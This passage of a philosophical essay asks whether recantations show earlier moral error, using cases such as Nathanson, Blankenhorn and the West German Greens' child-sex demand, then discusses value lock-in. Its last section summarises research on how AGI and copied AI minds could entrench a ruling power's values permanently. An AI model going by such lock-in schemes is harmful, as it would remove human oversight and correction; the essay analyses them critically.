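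A separate team would then look for recantations over a fixed period, say eighty years, and record who made them and what reasons they gave at the time. At least two people would code each case independently. If one reform in twenty led to a recantation, a list of 1,000 reforms would produce about 50 cases, which is enough to compare broad patterns but not to separate many causes. The researchers shouldn't count a reform as a success just because nobody had recanted by the end of the period. Medical researchers have statistical methods for a similar problem, which arises when patients are still alive at the end of a study.

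The hardest part would be deciding which reforms were mistakes, because coders who used their own moral beliefs would build the circularity into the data. They could instead judge each reform twice, first by the aims and limits its supporters stated at the start and then by the standards of the people living with it fifty years later. The reforms that failed by the old standards but passed by the new ones would include both real progress and any mistakes that a change of values had hidden. Researchers couldn't separate the two from these judgements alone, but they could find out how common such reforms are and whether they are rarer where the people affected had a say.

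## Whether a change of mind is evidence of an earlier error

Las Casas and Goddard are easy to believe when they say they had been wrong, because almost everyone now shares their later views. On a question that still divides people, a recantation mostly impresses those who already hold the speaker's new view, while everyone else thinks he was right the first time.

### Two men who changed sides

Bernard Nathanson, a New York obstetrician, helped found the National Association for the Repeal of Abortion Laws in 1969. He also directed what he described as the largest abortion facility in the Western world. In 1974, a year after the Supreme Court established a nationwide right to abortion, he wrote in a medical journal of his "increasing certainty that I had in fact presided over 60,000 deaths". According to an obituary carried by The Aquila Report, ultrasound and fetoscopy made him more uneasy.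 He later wrote that doctors could now see the fetus, measure it and even come to love it. He stopped performing abortions around the end of the 1970s and campaigned against abortion for the rest of his life.

Nathanson's religion doesn't explain how his doubts about abortion began. The Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Dr. Nathanson, abortion proponent turned pro-life advocate, dies at 84* reports that he called himself a Jewish atheist for many years and became a Catholic only in 1996, 22 years after he published those doubts.

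Supporters of legal abortion can reply that ultrasound shows what a fetus looks like, but not how its claims compare with a woman's right to decide about her own body. Opponents can answer that people have often come to recognise others as fellow human beings by seeing them more clearly. Both arguments are about abortion, and Nathanson's change of mind doesn't strengthen or weaken either of them.

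David Blankenhorn, founder of a think tank called the Institute for American Values, published a book against same-sex marriage in 2007. He argued that marriage serves to keep mothers and fathers together to raise their children. In 2010 he was the final witness in defence of California's ban on same-sex marriage, according to Reuters' *Former foe of gay marriage in California now favors unions* (2012). Two years later he announced in the New York Times that he accepted same-sex marriage.

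*One of the Most Prominent Marriage Equality Critics Dramatically Recants* (Weinstein) lists the three main reasons Blankenhorn gave for changing his mind: the equal dignity of homosexual love, comity (he was tired of the culture wars) and respect for an emerging consensus. *Pro-Prop 8 witness has change of heart, now supports marriage equality* (Thomaston, 2012) also quotes his regret that much of the opposition to gay marriage seemed to come from hostility to gay people. This disturbed him as a Southerner whose moral outlook the civil rights movement had formed. In an interview for *David Blankenhorn and The Battle Over Same-sex Marriage* (Oppenheimer, 2012), he said he knew of no evidence that fighting gay marriage had made Americans value marriage more.

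Blankenhorn took back less than the headlines suggested. Harrison and Shafer, reporting for KQED, point out that he still believed children have a right to know and be cared for by their two parents, the principle that had led him to oppose same-sex marriage. A critic in The Nation's *What's Still the Matter With David Blankenhorn* complained that his views on marriage itself hadn't changed at all. His three main reasons for changing his position were comity, consensus and the equal dignity of homosexual love. Only the last bears directly on whether he had been wrong, because he could have accepted the other two as reasons to stop fighting while thinking he had been right all along.

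If someone asserts a claim and later denies it, they were wrong at one of those times, but the change doesn't show which. People also change their minds about abortion in both directions. Rob Schenck, an evangelical minister who had campaigned against abortion for decades, wrote in 2019 that he now wanted to keep the constitutional right to it. Someone who counts Nathanson's change of mind as evidence against abortion has to count Schenck's as evidence for the other side.

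### How people remember and predict their own values

People who say they used to be wrong are describing a former self from memory. *From chump to champ* (Wilson and Ross, 2001) proposes that people maintain a good opinion of themselves partly by criticising their past selves. In two of its six studies, participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present selves. In another, participants thought they had improved even though the ratings they had given at the time showed no improvement. Participants also saw more improvement in themselves than in siblings and acquaintances over the same period.

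If people do this with their moral opinions too, a reformer may judge his earlier views mistaken whether or not his present ones are better. The Millian test has the same weakness, because it relies on people comparing their present life with one they remember.

The effect may not be as reliable or as self-serving as it first appeared. *Change Over Time* reports a failed replication, in which participants rated themselves and others as highly for three and a half months earlier as for the present. Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on vanity. They assume that good qualities are more common than bad ones but less varied. Someone who thinks about how he has changed is looking for differences, and differences are more likely to be faults.

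People also seem to expect their present values to last. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through a television show's website and asked them to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. They then asked a random half to answer as they would have done ten years earlier, and the others to answer as they expected to in ten years' time. They compared, for example, how much change 30-year-olds predicted over the next decade with how much 40-year-olds remembered over the last one. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but remained among those over 50.

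The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a flaw in this comparison, and *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) agrees with him. Suppose a woman thinks that tradition is equally likely to become two points more important to her or two points less. Her best guess is that it will stay the same, so the researchers record a predicted change of zero. Ten years later she will have moved two points in one direction or the other. If X is the change, the researchers compared |E[X]|, the size of the expected change, with E|X|, the expected size of the change. The second is never smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever the change could go either way. People who made the best possible predictions would therefore still seem to have the illusion.

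The researchers had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking in which direction, and people still expected less change than others remembered. But this question wasn't about values. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, adds that the study of values relied on memory and had no data on how much anyone's values had actually changed. For personality, the researchers could compare their results with a separate survey that had followed people for about a decade.

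Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, asked 155 American students about their personality and values twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. Each time the students also predicted their later answers or recalled their earlier ones. They underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed. Part of this gap may be noise, since people's answers to the same question vary a little from day to day, and the researchers' method counts that variation as change. Ellenberg's objection also applies to the predictions.

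It doesn't apply to their findings about the direction of change. The students predicted more improvement than took place, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, largely because they failed to foresee getting worse. In the first group, students whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of almost 4 points out of 100, but their ratings dropped by an average of 12. The students' memories were more balanced. The first group remembered more improvement in their values than their answers showed, but the second group did not, and there was no reliable bias across all the measures. This counts against a general habit of disparaging one's past self, although Wilson and Ross expected the habit to be strongest for distant selves, and reformers often recant after decades.

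The researchers, too, had to judge improvement by present values. They counted a value's rise in importance as an improvement because most people in a separate sample said they would welcome it.

The participants in these studies were ordinary adults and students, not reformers, and they answered questions about broad values rather than particular moral issues. Still, the results give some reason to be cautious about the confidence of people who have recanted. Someone who has changed his mind once knows that he can be wrong for years without noticing, yet he may assume that he won't change his mind again.

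### Why each side expects to win

People also expect others to come round to their views. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) asked 254 Americans for their opinions on nine subjects and how they thought public opinion would change. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain, 91 per cent thought that more Americans would agree with them in 20 years. So did 53 per cent of those who wanted it to be harder to obtain, though the two groups can't both be right. On same-sex marriage, 85 per cent of participants predicted a shift towards their own view.

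These expectations aren't always biased, because supporters of same-sex marriage could point to polls that had moved their way for years. But the pattern also appeared for cola and phone brands, where participants had less reason to expect opinion to move towards their own. In another study of 824 people, most participants in China, Japan and Britain expected their country to share their political outlook in 20 years, but in the Netherlands 45 per cent did, which was not clearly more than chance.

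Someone who expects opinion to move towards their own view will probably find a convert from the other side easy to explain, as a person who got there early. They may be tempted to explain a defector from their own side as tired, ambitious or afraid. One of the studies suggests a partial remedy. The researchers asked some people to write down why a sensible person might prefer the phone system they had chosen, and asked others why a sensible person might prefer its rival. In the first group, 85 per cent thought their own choice would be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70 per cent in the second. The result may not carry over to moral questions such as abortion, but the same exercise would be worth trying before deciding what a defector's change of mind proves.

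### Defending an opinion one had just rejected

People who recant usually give reasons, and good reasons make a recantation more convincing. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed how easily people can produce reasons for a moral opinion they don't hold. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible, and the rest rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email.

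The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over part of the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off, revealing a set of statements, some of which had the opposite meaning. The ratings did not change, so a woman who had strongly agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should not. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which were to reversed statements.

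Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three independent raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53 per cent of participants went on to argue clearly for the opposite of what they had just said. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than others. Even when participants had chosen one end of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

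Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population has no real opinions on such matters. They suggest that some of this flexibility may be reasonable on complicated questions, where a person can see the point of both sides. The sample was small and fairly young, with an average age of about 30. But *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that other researchers have replicated the basic effect, called choice blindness, in various domains.

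Unlike someone filling in a form in a park, Nathanson and Blankenhorn had argued about one subject for years and knew they had changed sides. In the Swedish study, politically active people were more likely to notice a reversal on a current issue than on a general principle. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone came to a view for the reasons they give.

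People see their former selves "through the lens of the present", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science*, and reconstruct what they used to think from what they think now. It is therefore better to check a person's explanation for a change of mind against what they wrote at the time. Nathanson's 1974 article, for example, is better evidence of how his doubts began than his 1996 memoir.

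### What makes a recantation informative

A recantation is evidence of an earlier error only if the speaker would be more likely to recant a wrong view than a right one. This can be the case when the speaker loses something by recanting, cites new evidence, can justify the change by his earlier principles, or when others have independently changed their minds in the same way.

Someone who loses friends or a career by recanting is probably sincere, whereas someone who gains by it may not be. Nathanson risked his standing among his allies in 1974, before he had any place in the movement against abortion. He told an interviewer in 1987 that "on a gut, emotional level" he had still favoured abortion, according to The New American's *Bernard Nathanson, Abortionist Turned Pro-Life Champion, Dies at 84*. He risked less with his later statements, since by then he was a celebrated figure on the other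 side. Blankenhorn disappointed people who had relied on him in court, but he was moving towards what he described as the view of most of the national elite.

The West German recantations are the weakest evidence of a sincere change of mind, because the Greens' leaders apologised after a scandal, when refusing would have harmed them more. But even a recantation made at great personal sacrifice shows only that the speaker believes it, since people can make great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

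New evidence matters more because other people can examine it without trusting the speaker, but it has to bear on the point in dispute. Nathanson's images gave people new information about the fetus, but both sides can accept all of it and still disagree about what follows. Blankenhorn had learned that the campaign against same-sex marriage wasn't strengthening marriage. That is a good reason to give up the campaign, but it doesn't show whether same-sex marriage would weaken the tie between parents and children, as he had feared. The hostility he found among his allies doesn't show this either, because people can hold a correct view for ugly reasons.

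In West Germany, the survivors' testimony was central because it contradicted the reformers' claim about harm. Most of it came after the party had changed its mind, but it is still relevant to whether the party was right to do so.

A recantation is harder to dismiss as a result of changed values if it also follows from the speaker's earlier principles. In 1969 Nathanson presumably already thought it wrong to kill an innocent person. By that principle, what he was doing was wrong if a fetus is an innocent person. But campaigners for legal abortion argued that women should decide about their own bodies and that illegal abortions were killing them, and he could have gone on believing both. So once he came to see the fetus differently, his earlier principles conflicted.

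When Blankenhorn changed his mind about same-sex marriage, his principle about children and their parents still counted against it, as he understood that principle, while what he had learned from the civil rights movement counted in favour. He came to give more weight to the latter, and someone who weighs the two differently has no reason to follow him. The West German critics did not have to weigh one principle against another, because their argument about consent relied on the reformers' own principle.

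A recantation that fails this condition can still be right. People who came to condemn forced sterilisation by a standard the eugenicists lacked may have a better standard. But their change of mind gives someone who rejects that standard little reason to adopt it.

Agreement among people who changed their minds independently can be strong evidence that their earlier opinion was wrong. Suppose an opinion is as likely to be right as wrong, and each recantation is twice as likely if the opinion is wrong. One recantation raises the chance that it is wrong from 50 to 67 per cent. Five independent ones raise it to 97 per cent. If four of the five people were only following the first, the chance stays at 67 per cent. Recantations of the opposite opinion lower the chance, so a fair estimate has to count changes of mind in both directions.

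Counting converts is not enough either. If a movement with 100,000 members loses 100 of them to the other side, and a movement with 10,000 loses 20, the larger one has supplied five times as many converts, but the smaller one has lost twice the share of its members.

On abortion, prominent people have changed their minds in both directions, and nobody seems to have a reliable count of either, so Nathanson's example alone is weak evidence. On same-sex marriage, far more Americans have moved towards acceptance than away from it. Supporters can argue that many of them changed independently, after getting to know gay friends or relatives, but opponents can reply that they watched the same television and felt the same social pressure. Blankenhorn's change adds little to the count because the emerging consensus was one of his reasons, so citing him as further evidence for it counts some of the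 same opinions twice.

The West German reversal is better evidence of an earlier error. Eberhard Schorsch withdrew a claim he had made as an expert, while the gay working group in Baden-Württemberg broke with its federal partners because it wanted to work on other things. In Britain, the National Council for Civil Liberties expelled its paedophile affiliate in 1983, before the German Greens had settled the question. These people had different interests and answered to different audiences, and hardly anyone seems to have moved back since. The party leaders' apologies of 2014 and 2015 are much weaker evidence, because they all followed the same scandal.

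## Whether the error could have been recognised in advance

When delegates voted at Saarbrücken in March 1980, the experts had not yet withdrawn their claims, and the survivors of Kentler's placements had not yet come forward. To vote well, a delegate needed evidence that was already available. The magazine The Philosopher raises the similar problem of how the few people who opposed slavery in the ancient world could have been justified before anyone had tested their arguments against the other side's. Part of the answer is that people can have good evidence for a claim before they win the argument about it.

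### What the mistakes of earlier opponents prove

Reformers often point out that the opponents of earlier reforms turned out to be wrong, and infer that the opponents of the latest one are probably wrong too. The inference is weak because people remember the reforms their society adopted and forget most of those it dropped.

The success rate of adopted reforms can overstate the chance that a new proposal is right. Suppose reformers propose 20 extensions of accepted principles. Their society adopts 10, and people still approve of 9 of them. It drops the other 10, of which 8 were errors and 2 would have been improvements. The success rate is 90 per cent among the adopted extensions but only 55 per cent among all those proposed (11 of 20). Someone judging a new proposal can't yet tell whether it will be adopted, so the lower figure is the right starting point. The opponents were right about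 the other 9 proposals.

Some abandoned causes are still on record. In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, published in The Root, Appiah recalls societies for the suppression of vice that campaigned against claret, contraceptives and sexually candid novels. The West German demand is another such cause, though even the Greens forgot about it for years.

The tally also depends on present standards, which the adopted extensions helped to form. Suppose 3 of the 9 apparent successes were mistakes that people can no longer see, and 2 of the 8 apparent errors would have been improvements. Then 6 of the adopted extensions and 4 of the dropped ones were good, so the success rate among proposals was 50 per cent, but nobody could discover this by counting more carefully by the same standards.

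The record is more useful for judging arguments than for judging people. Gruhl's group opposed the 1980 demand with the same natural-law argument that would have kept adult homosexuality illegal, so a delegate who had seen that argument fail could reasonably discount it. But Schwarzer and Amendt's argument from power had not failed in the dispute over adult homosexuality, because nobody could have used it against sex between two grown men.

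### Five warning signs

A delegate could also have examined the demand itself. Five warning signs seem worth checking:

- The people who bear the risk cannot speak for themselves or refuse.
- The people arguing for the change stand to gain from it.
- The factual claims behind it have little support.
- Any harm would be hidden or irreversible.
- The new case does not meet the principle's own conditions. A right to decide for oneself, for example, presupposes someone who is able to decide.

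Some of these overlap with Kitcher's conditions for moral inquiry, but one person can check them without arranging a conversation.

All five applied to the West German demand, and the evidence for each was public by the end of 1980. That year Schwarzer complained, as quoted in Jungle World, that the adults talked only about their own sexual feelings and did not really discuss what was happening to the children. The campaigners included the paedophiles' association, which openly represented paedophiles' interests. According to the Göttinger Institut für Demokratieforschung, a German society for social psychiatry named this association as a contact for further information when it held a conference in 1980 on abolishing several laws on sexual offences.

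The institute also reports that scientists who supported the demand themselves called for more research to establish valid findings, partly because they wanted grants. Any harm was likely to stay hidden, because the contact took place in private and a child might not be believed. Freud's view that many reports of childhood sexual abuse were pure fantasy still had some influence on the student movement. Finkelhor had already argued that children cannot give informed consent, which a right to sexual self-determination requires.

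Some of this information took effort to find, since few delegates had probably read an American sociologist's work on the subject. But anyone in the hall could have noticed who was campaigning for the demand and who was missing from the debate.

### The same signs in three good reforms

Warning signs are useless if they apply equally to good reforms. The table checks the five signs against the West German demand and three extensions that are now widely approved, using what people could have known while the reforms were in dispute. A sign counts as a hit if it applied to the demand and as a false alarm if it applied to one of the extensions.

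| Warning sign | Sexual self-determination applied to children | Abolition of slavery | Women's suffrage | Decriminalisation of adult homosexuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those at risk cannot speak or refuse | Hit: the party did not hear from children | Partial false alarm: slaves had no vote, but they escaped, rebelled and published memoirs | No alarm: women could speak, and could stay at home on polling day | No alarm: either man could refuse |
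| Advocates gain | Hit: paedophiles campaigned for it | Partial false alarm: former slaves campaigned, but so did many people with nothing to gain | False alarm: suffragists wanted the vote | Partial false alarm: gay men campaigned, but so did law professors |
| Weak factual claims | Hit: no reliable data on harm | Partial false alarm: strong evidence of cruelty, weak forecasts about free labour | Partial false alarm: few places had tried it | Partial false alarm: many doctors called homosexuality an illness |
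| Hidden or irreversible harm | Hit: abuse in private, with lasting effects | No alarm: planters' losses were visible, and money could make them good | No alarm: anyone could see the election results | No alarm: an adult could report force, which remained a crime |
| Principle's conditions not met | Hit: a child cannot give informed consent | False alarm: defenders of slavery called slaves unfit for freedom | False alarm: opponents said women lacked political judgement | No alarm: grown men can consent |
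| Total, counting a partial alarm as half | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The West German demand scores twice as high as any of the good reforms, but this is partly because the signs came from that case. Las Casas's proposal to send African slaves to the Caribbean is a somewhat fairer test, and it scores just as high. Nobody had asked the Africans, the colonists wanted their labour, and Las Casas hadn't checked how traders got their captives. The slave raids took place far out of Spanish sight, and the principle he relied on allowed the enslavement only of captives from a just war.

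Prohibition was also a mistake, but it had few of the signs, and voters saw that it was failing and corrected it. The signs may therefore be more useful for identifying mistakes that will be hard to correct than mistakes in general.

Good causes also often have advocates who stand to gain, so it's more useful to ask who would lose by the change and whether they can object. Men lost their monopoly on voting when women gained the vote, but they could object because they held every seat in the parliaments that decided the matter. The good reforms mostly gave people an option they were free to decline, as women could with voting, whereas the West German demand would have given adults an option that harmed children, who could not refuse.

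Claims about capacity caused the worst false alarms, and Buchanan and Powell explain why such claims were convincing. Where women or black people get only the most basic education and can do only menial work, they have little chance to show higher abilities, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they have none. One way to test such a claim is to look at members of the group who have had the chance to develop those abilities. Anyone who heard Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became one of the most famous speakers in America, had good evidence against the claim that black people were unfit for freedom. The same test supports the claim that young children lack certain adult capacities, because no amount of schooling gives a six-year-old an adult's understanding of sex or makes the child independent of adults.

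Hindsight also makes the scoring easier. An opponent of women's suffrage in 1900 could have said that if mothers took up politics, their children would suffer at home, out of sight and with no say. Scored on that claim, women's suffrage gets 4.5, almost as much as the West German demand. The opponent would have needed evidence that voting every few years makes someone a worse mother, but people who already believed it might not have looked for any. Checking who has been heard is less open to this bias than predicting harm.

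### Williams on ongoing moral catastrophe

Someone who rejected every suspicious reform might still be taking part in something terrible, because existing practices can be wrong too. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that Western societies are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility, as with slavery.

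One of Williams's two arguments is inductive. Nearly every past society had terrible moral blind spots, and many of the people who had them were sincere. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If present values are right, his generation is the first to have grown up with them as common sense, and he thinks it would be naive to assume that his generation is so special.

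This argument judges past societies by present values, but part of it doesn't depend on them. Societies have disagreed about slavery, punishment and war, and at most one of several conflicting outlooks can be entirely right. Concluding that all the others are catastrophically wrong requires a moral standard. Williams also assumes moral realism. A reader of *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post that defends him, accepts that people in a hundred years may well condemn the present, but objects that there is no one true standpoint from which to judge.

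His other argument is that there are many ways to be catastrophically wrong. Suppose someone considers 15 practices, such as legal abortion, current levels of imprisonment and current aid to the poor, and is 95 per cent confident that each is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. The chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe is therefore about 54 per cent, even though the chance for each is only 5 per cent.

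The chance that at least one of the 15 practices is a catastrophe depends heavily on how the risks are related. If each has a 5 per cent chance and no two could both be catastrophes, the chance is 15 × 5 = 75 per cent. If either all of them are catastrophes or none are, it is only 5 per cent. Williams points out that some possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which raises the chance. But others may have a common cause. If people are wrong about which beings count morally, several practices may be wrong as a result. A common cause makes it less likely that any practice is wrong, but makes the outcome worse if one is, because others are then likely to be wrong too.

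People can't guard against moral error simply by avoiding everything that might be wrong. If abortion is as serious as murder, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If it isn't, many women who continue unplanned pregnancies out of duty are giving up careers and other plans for no good reason. Doing as little as possible wouldn't help either, because people may have duties to rescue others.

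Williams therefore recommends faster progress in ethics and science, so that people find their mistakes sooner, and laws that are easy to change. He suggests sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. He also thinks that ending an unknown catastrophe could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. He would consider reducing privacy, and reducing medical care aimed at prolonging the lives of the elderly or relieving their suffering, if there were reason to think these measures would work. He concedes that such extreme measures may need reversing later. Several of the warning signs apply to the proposal about medical care. Many dying patients can't speak for themselves, nobody has shown that neglecting them would speed up moral progress, and they could not get their last months back.

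### Animals and future people

Existing practices can have the warning signs too. The animals in factory farms cannot speak or refuse, the people who defend the farms often profit from them or like cheap meat, and most of the suffering is out of public view. The main risks of a reform would fall on people who can object, including the half a million American workers in meat processing who, as Williams notes, would have to retrain. Here, the signs count against the practice more than against the reform.

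The total wrong can be very large even if each animal counts for little. Williams supposes that a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person and that killing it is a hundredth as wrong. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year, which would then be as bad as killing a million people.

In a passage quoted in Oxfam's *What will future generations condemn us for?*, Appiah proposes three signs that later generations will condemn an existing practice. People have already heard the arguments against it, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral argument, and its supporters avoid inconvenient truths. Slavery had all three, and people who bought slave-grown sugar and cotton preferred not to think about how it was produced. Goodwin's *Future Shame* reports that industrial meat production is one of Appiah's four candidates for future condemnation.

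These signs could have misled a delegate in 1980. Many people had heard the arguments against the laws that protected children, and Gruhl's group defended the laws by appealing to human nature. A delegate who listened only to Gruhl might have expected later generations to condemn the laws, but Schwarzer offered a moral argument for keeping them. Anyone using these signs therefore needs to look for the best defence of a practice, which may not be the most common one.

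Extending moral concern to other beings can also go too far. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that the principles in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems invite people to give human interests drastically less priority, and that the books play this down. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. On a common estimate, about ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any time. If each counted for a millionth of a person, together they would count for over a thousand times as much as all living people. Acting on this would require a level of confidence in the one-millionth figure that nobody has.

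Future people can't speak either, but they would bear the risks of building a dam as well as the risks of not building it, so their silence favours neither choice. It is more useful to ask which choice they could more easily undo, especially when a decision is meant to be permanent.

### Karnofsky's future-proof ethics

Karnofsky, in *Future-proof ethics* (2022), looks for a way to make moral decisions that will still seem right after a great deal of moral progress. He distrusts case-by-case intuition because convenience, fashion and disgust at people who are different can distort it, so he would derive his judgements from a few carefully examined principles. He compares this to using the law of gravity, which gives better predictions about unfamiliar objects than guesswork does.

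Karnofsky takes one principle from the economist John Harsanyi, whom he reads as showing that an ethics based on other people's needs and wants has to weigh all benefits and harms on a single scale. Enough small benefits can then outweigh any harm. The other principle is that every being capable of pleasure and suffering counts. Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, held similar views and supported the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts long before most people did.

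This record is less impressive if Bentham is famous partly because his causes won. A reader discussing *Future-proof ethics* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, gives the counterexample of James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and utilitarian who attacked Mill's defence of women's rights. Another reader observes that Roman Catholicism also derives its judgements from fixed principles, so being systematic isn't enough. That reader also calls the approach circular, an objection similar to one Karnofsky answered by distinguishing "improved" ethics from merely "changed" ethics.

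Karnofsky accepts that the record is only suggestive and doesn't fully endorse the system. He balances it against common sense and keeps some personal rules, such as not deceiving people, regardless of the calculation's result.

The West German case shows why such limits matter. The reformers systematically extended to children a principle that had worked for adults. They dismissed other people's horror as an inherited taboo, much as Karnofsky warns against mistaking disgust for a moral reason. Everyone agreed that children's suffering counted, so a delegate following his method would have had to estimate how much there would be, and most of the specialists said there would be little. A careful delegate might still have rejected the demand, because even a small chance of serious harm to a child outweighs what the adult gains. But the argument that children cannot consent, which doesn't depend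 on an estimate of harm, has no direct place in the method.

### What waiting costs

Delaying a reform because it has several warning signs harms people if the reform is justified. The House of Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade in 1791, and British ships carried hundreds of thousands more people into slavery before parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in national elections in 1959 and approved it only in 1971, so women who died in between never got to vote in a national election. The victims of delay are easy to overlook because they often have no vote.

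Let p be the chance that a reform is good, D the harm done by delaying it if it is good, H the harm done by adopting it if it is bad, and q the chance that waiting would expose a bad reform. Waiting does less expected harm than acting if

(1 − p) × q × H > p × D

With the 55 per cent success rate from the earlier example, people should wait if H is more than about 1.2 times D, provided that waiting is certain to expose a mistake. If waiting has only a one in four chance of exposing it, H has to be nearly five times D. Waiting is therefore worth much less if nobody uses the time to find out more. The Greens, for example, called for a discussion of the demand in 1980, but no federal congress ever settled the question.

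The harm of delaying the abolition of slavery was enormous and plain to see, while the claim that abolition would do harm rested largely on forecasts by people who profited from slavery. With the West German demand, by contrast, children lost nothing by waiting, because they could make their own decisions about sex once they were old enough to understand them, and the reform could have harmed them severely. A delegate who was unsure about the experts' claims could still have seen that the children had little to gain from the reform and much to lose.

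Reformers can often reduce the harm caused by delay by splitting a proposal. Gay men had a good reason to want change quickly, because the law treated them unequally until 1994. The Greens could have called for the repeal of section 175 at once without changing the laws that protected children, as the party's women's groups later insisted.

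## What this implies for making values permanent

Waiting to see how a reform turns out is useful only if people can still act on what they learn. In every correction described so far, somebody could still object, and the rules could still change. The women in the Greens had votes at party congresses, American voters could get Prohibition repealed, and survivors of Kentler's placements lived to describe them. Virginia could still apologise for its sterilisation law, although it took 78 years to do so.

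Value lock-in would remove these opportunities. The philosopher William MacAskill made it a main concern of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), warning that the values people adopt in the next few centuries might shape everything that follows. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it more exactly in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Before global value lock-in, powerful people or groups might end up with many different values. Afterwards, their values all fall within a much smaller range and are very unlikely ever to move outside it. Finnveden and his colleagues admit that this definition doesn't distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess from one that thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

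### How advanced AI could make values last

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make lock-in feasible. A written constitution records little of what its authors thought, so later readers disagree about how it applies to new cases. An AI system could preserve a whole mind that people could consult about any new case.

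Computers can also remove copying errors by comparing several copies and keeping the majority version. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a particular error, the chance that at least two contain it is about 0.03 per cent. More copies reduce this chance further.

The people who run an institution may not fully share its founders' aims, and their successors may have different aims again. AI systems that shared the founders' values could run the institution instead. These systems might change as they learned, so the institution could restart an unaltered copy for difficult decisions, or let several copies with different experiences vote. It could even keep its systems away from any reasoning that might change their values, which could mean stopping philosophy altogether. If it already dominated the world, it could also store copies in many places and watch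 for rivals. Leaving aside alien civilisations, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They claim only that this is possible, and they assume that somebody first learns how to give an AI system the intended values.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a government could use an AI system to enforce a constitution. Restarting the original AI to check its successors would be like asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, to interpret the American constitution.

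He also describes technologies that would remove the usual sources of moral change. Leaders who never died would never have to hand over power to a generation with different views. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also learn to choose their own future beliefs, and communities might press members to make their own loyalty unshakeable. Rulers who could design the values of new beings could create a population that sincerely endorsed the regime.

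That last possibility would make the sceptic's argument about later approval correct, because people designed to approve of their society's values would approve of good and bad changes alike.

A ruler would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. After ten such steps it would have secured more than 10,000 years. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to prevent lock-in could therefore come long before permanent control is possible.

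Hanson is much less worried. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, firms and nations can outlive their members and still change their values, so immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. It also doesn't let one power take over the world, since immortal beings could go on competing. He thinks the takeover scenario depends on a single AI improving very suddenly, which he doubts will happen. Death may also matter less than MacAskill supposes. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Even Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, lists it in *Weak point in “most important century”* as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history.

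### When it is worth staying open

Suppose a society has to choose between fixing its present values and leaving them open to change. Let p be the chance that its values are mistaken, q the chance that staying open would correct mistaken values, and d the chance that staying open would replace sound values with mistaken ones. Let L be the loss from ending up with the wrong values, and c the loss from openness itself, such as slower decisions and continuing conflict.

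If the society fixes its values, its expected loss is pL. If it stays open, it ends up with the wrong values either because they were mistaken and nobody corrected them, or because they were sound and somebody spoiled them. Its expected loss is then p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)dL + c. Staying open is therefore better if

pqL > (1 − p)dL + c

With p = 0.3, q = 0.5, d = 0.1 and c = 0.02L, the left side is 0.15L and the right side is 0.09L, so the society should stay open. If d is 0.3 instead, the right side rises to 0.23L and the society should make its values permanent. The answer changes when d reaches about 0.19.

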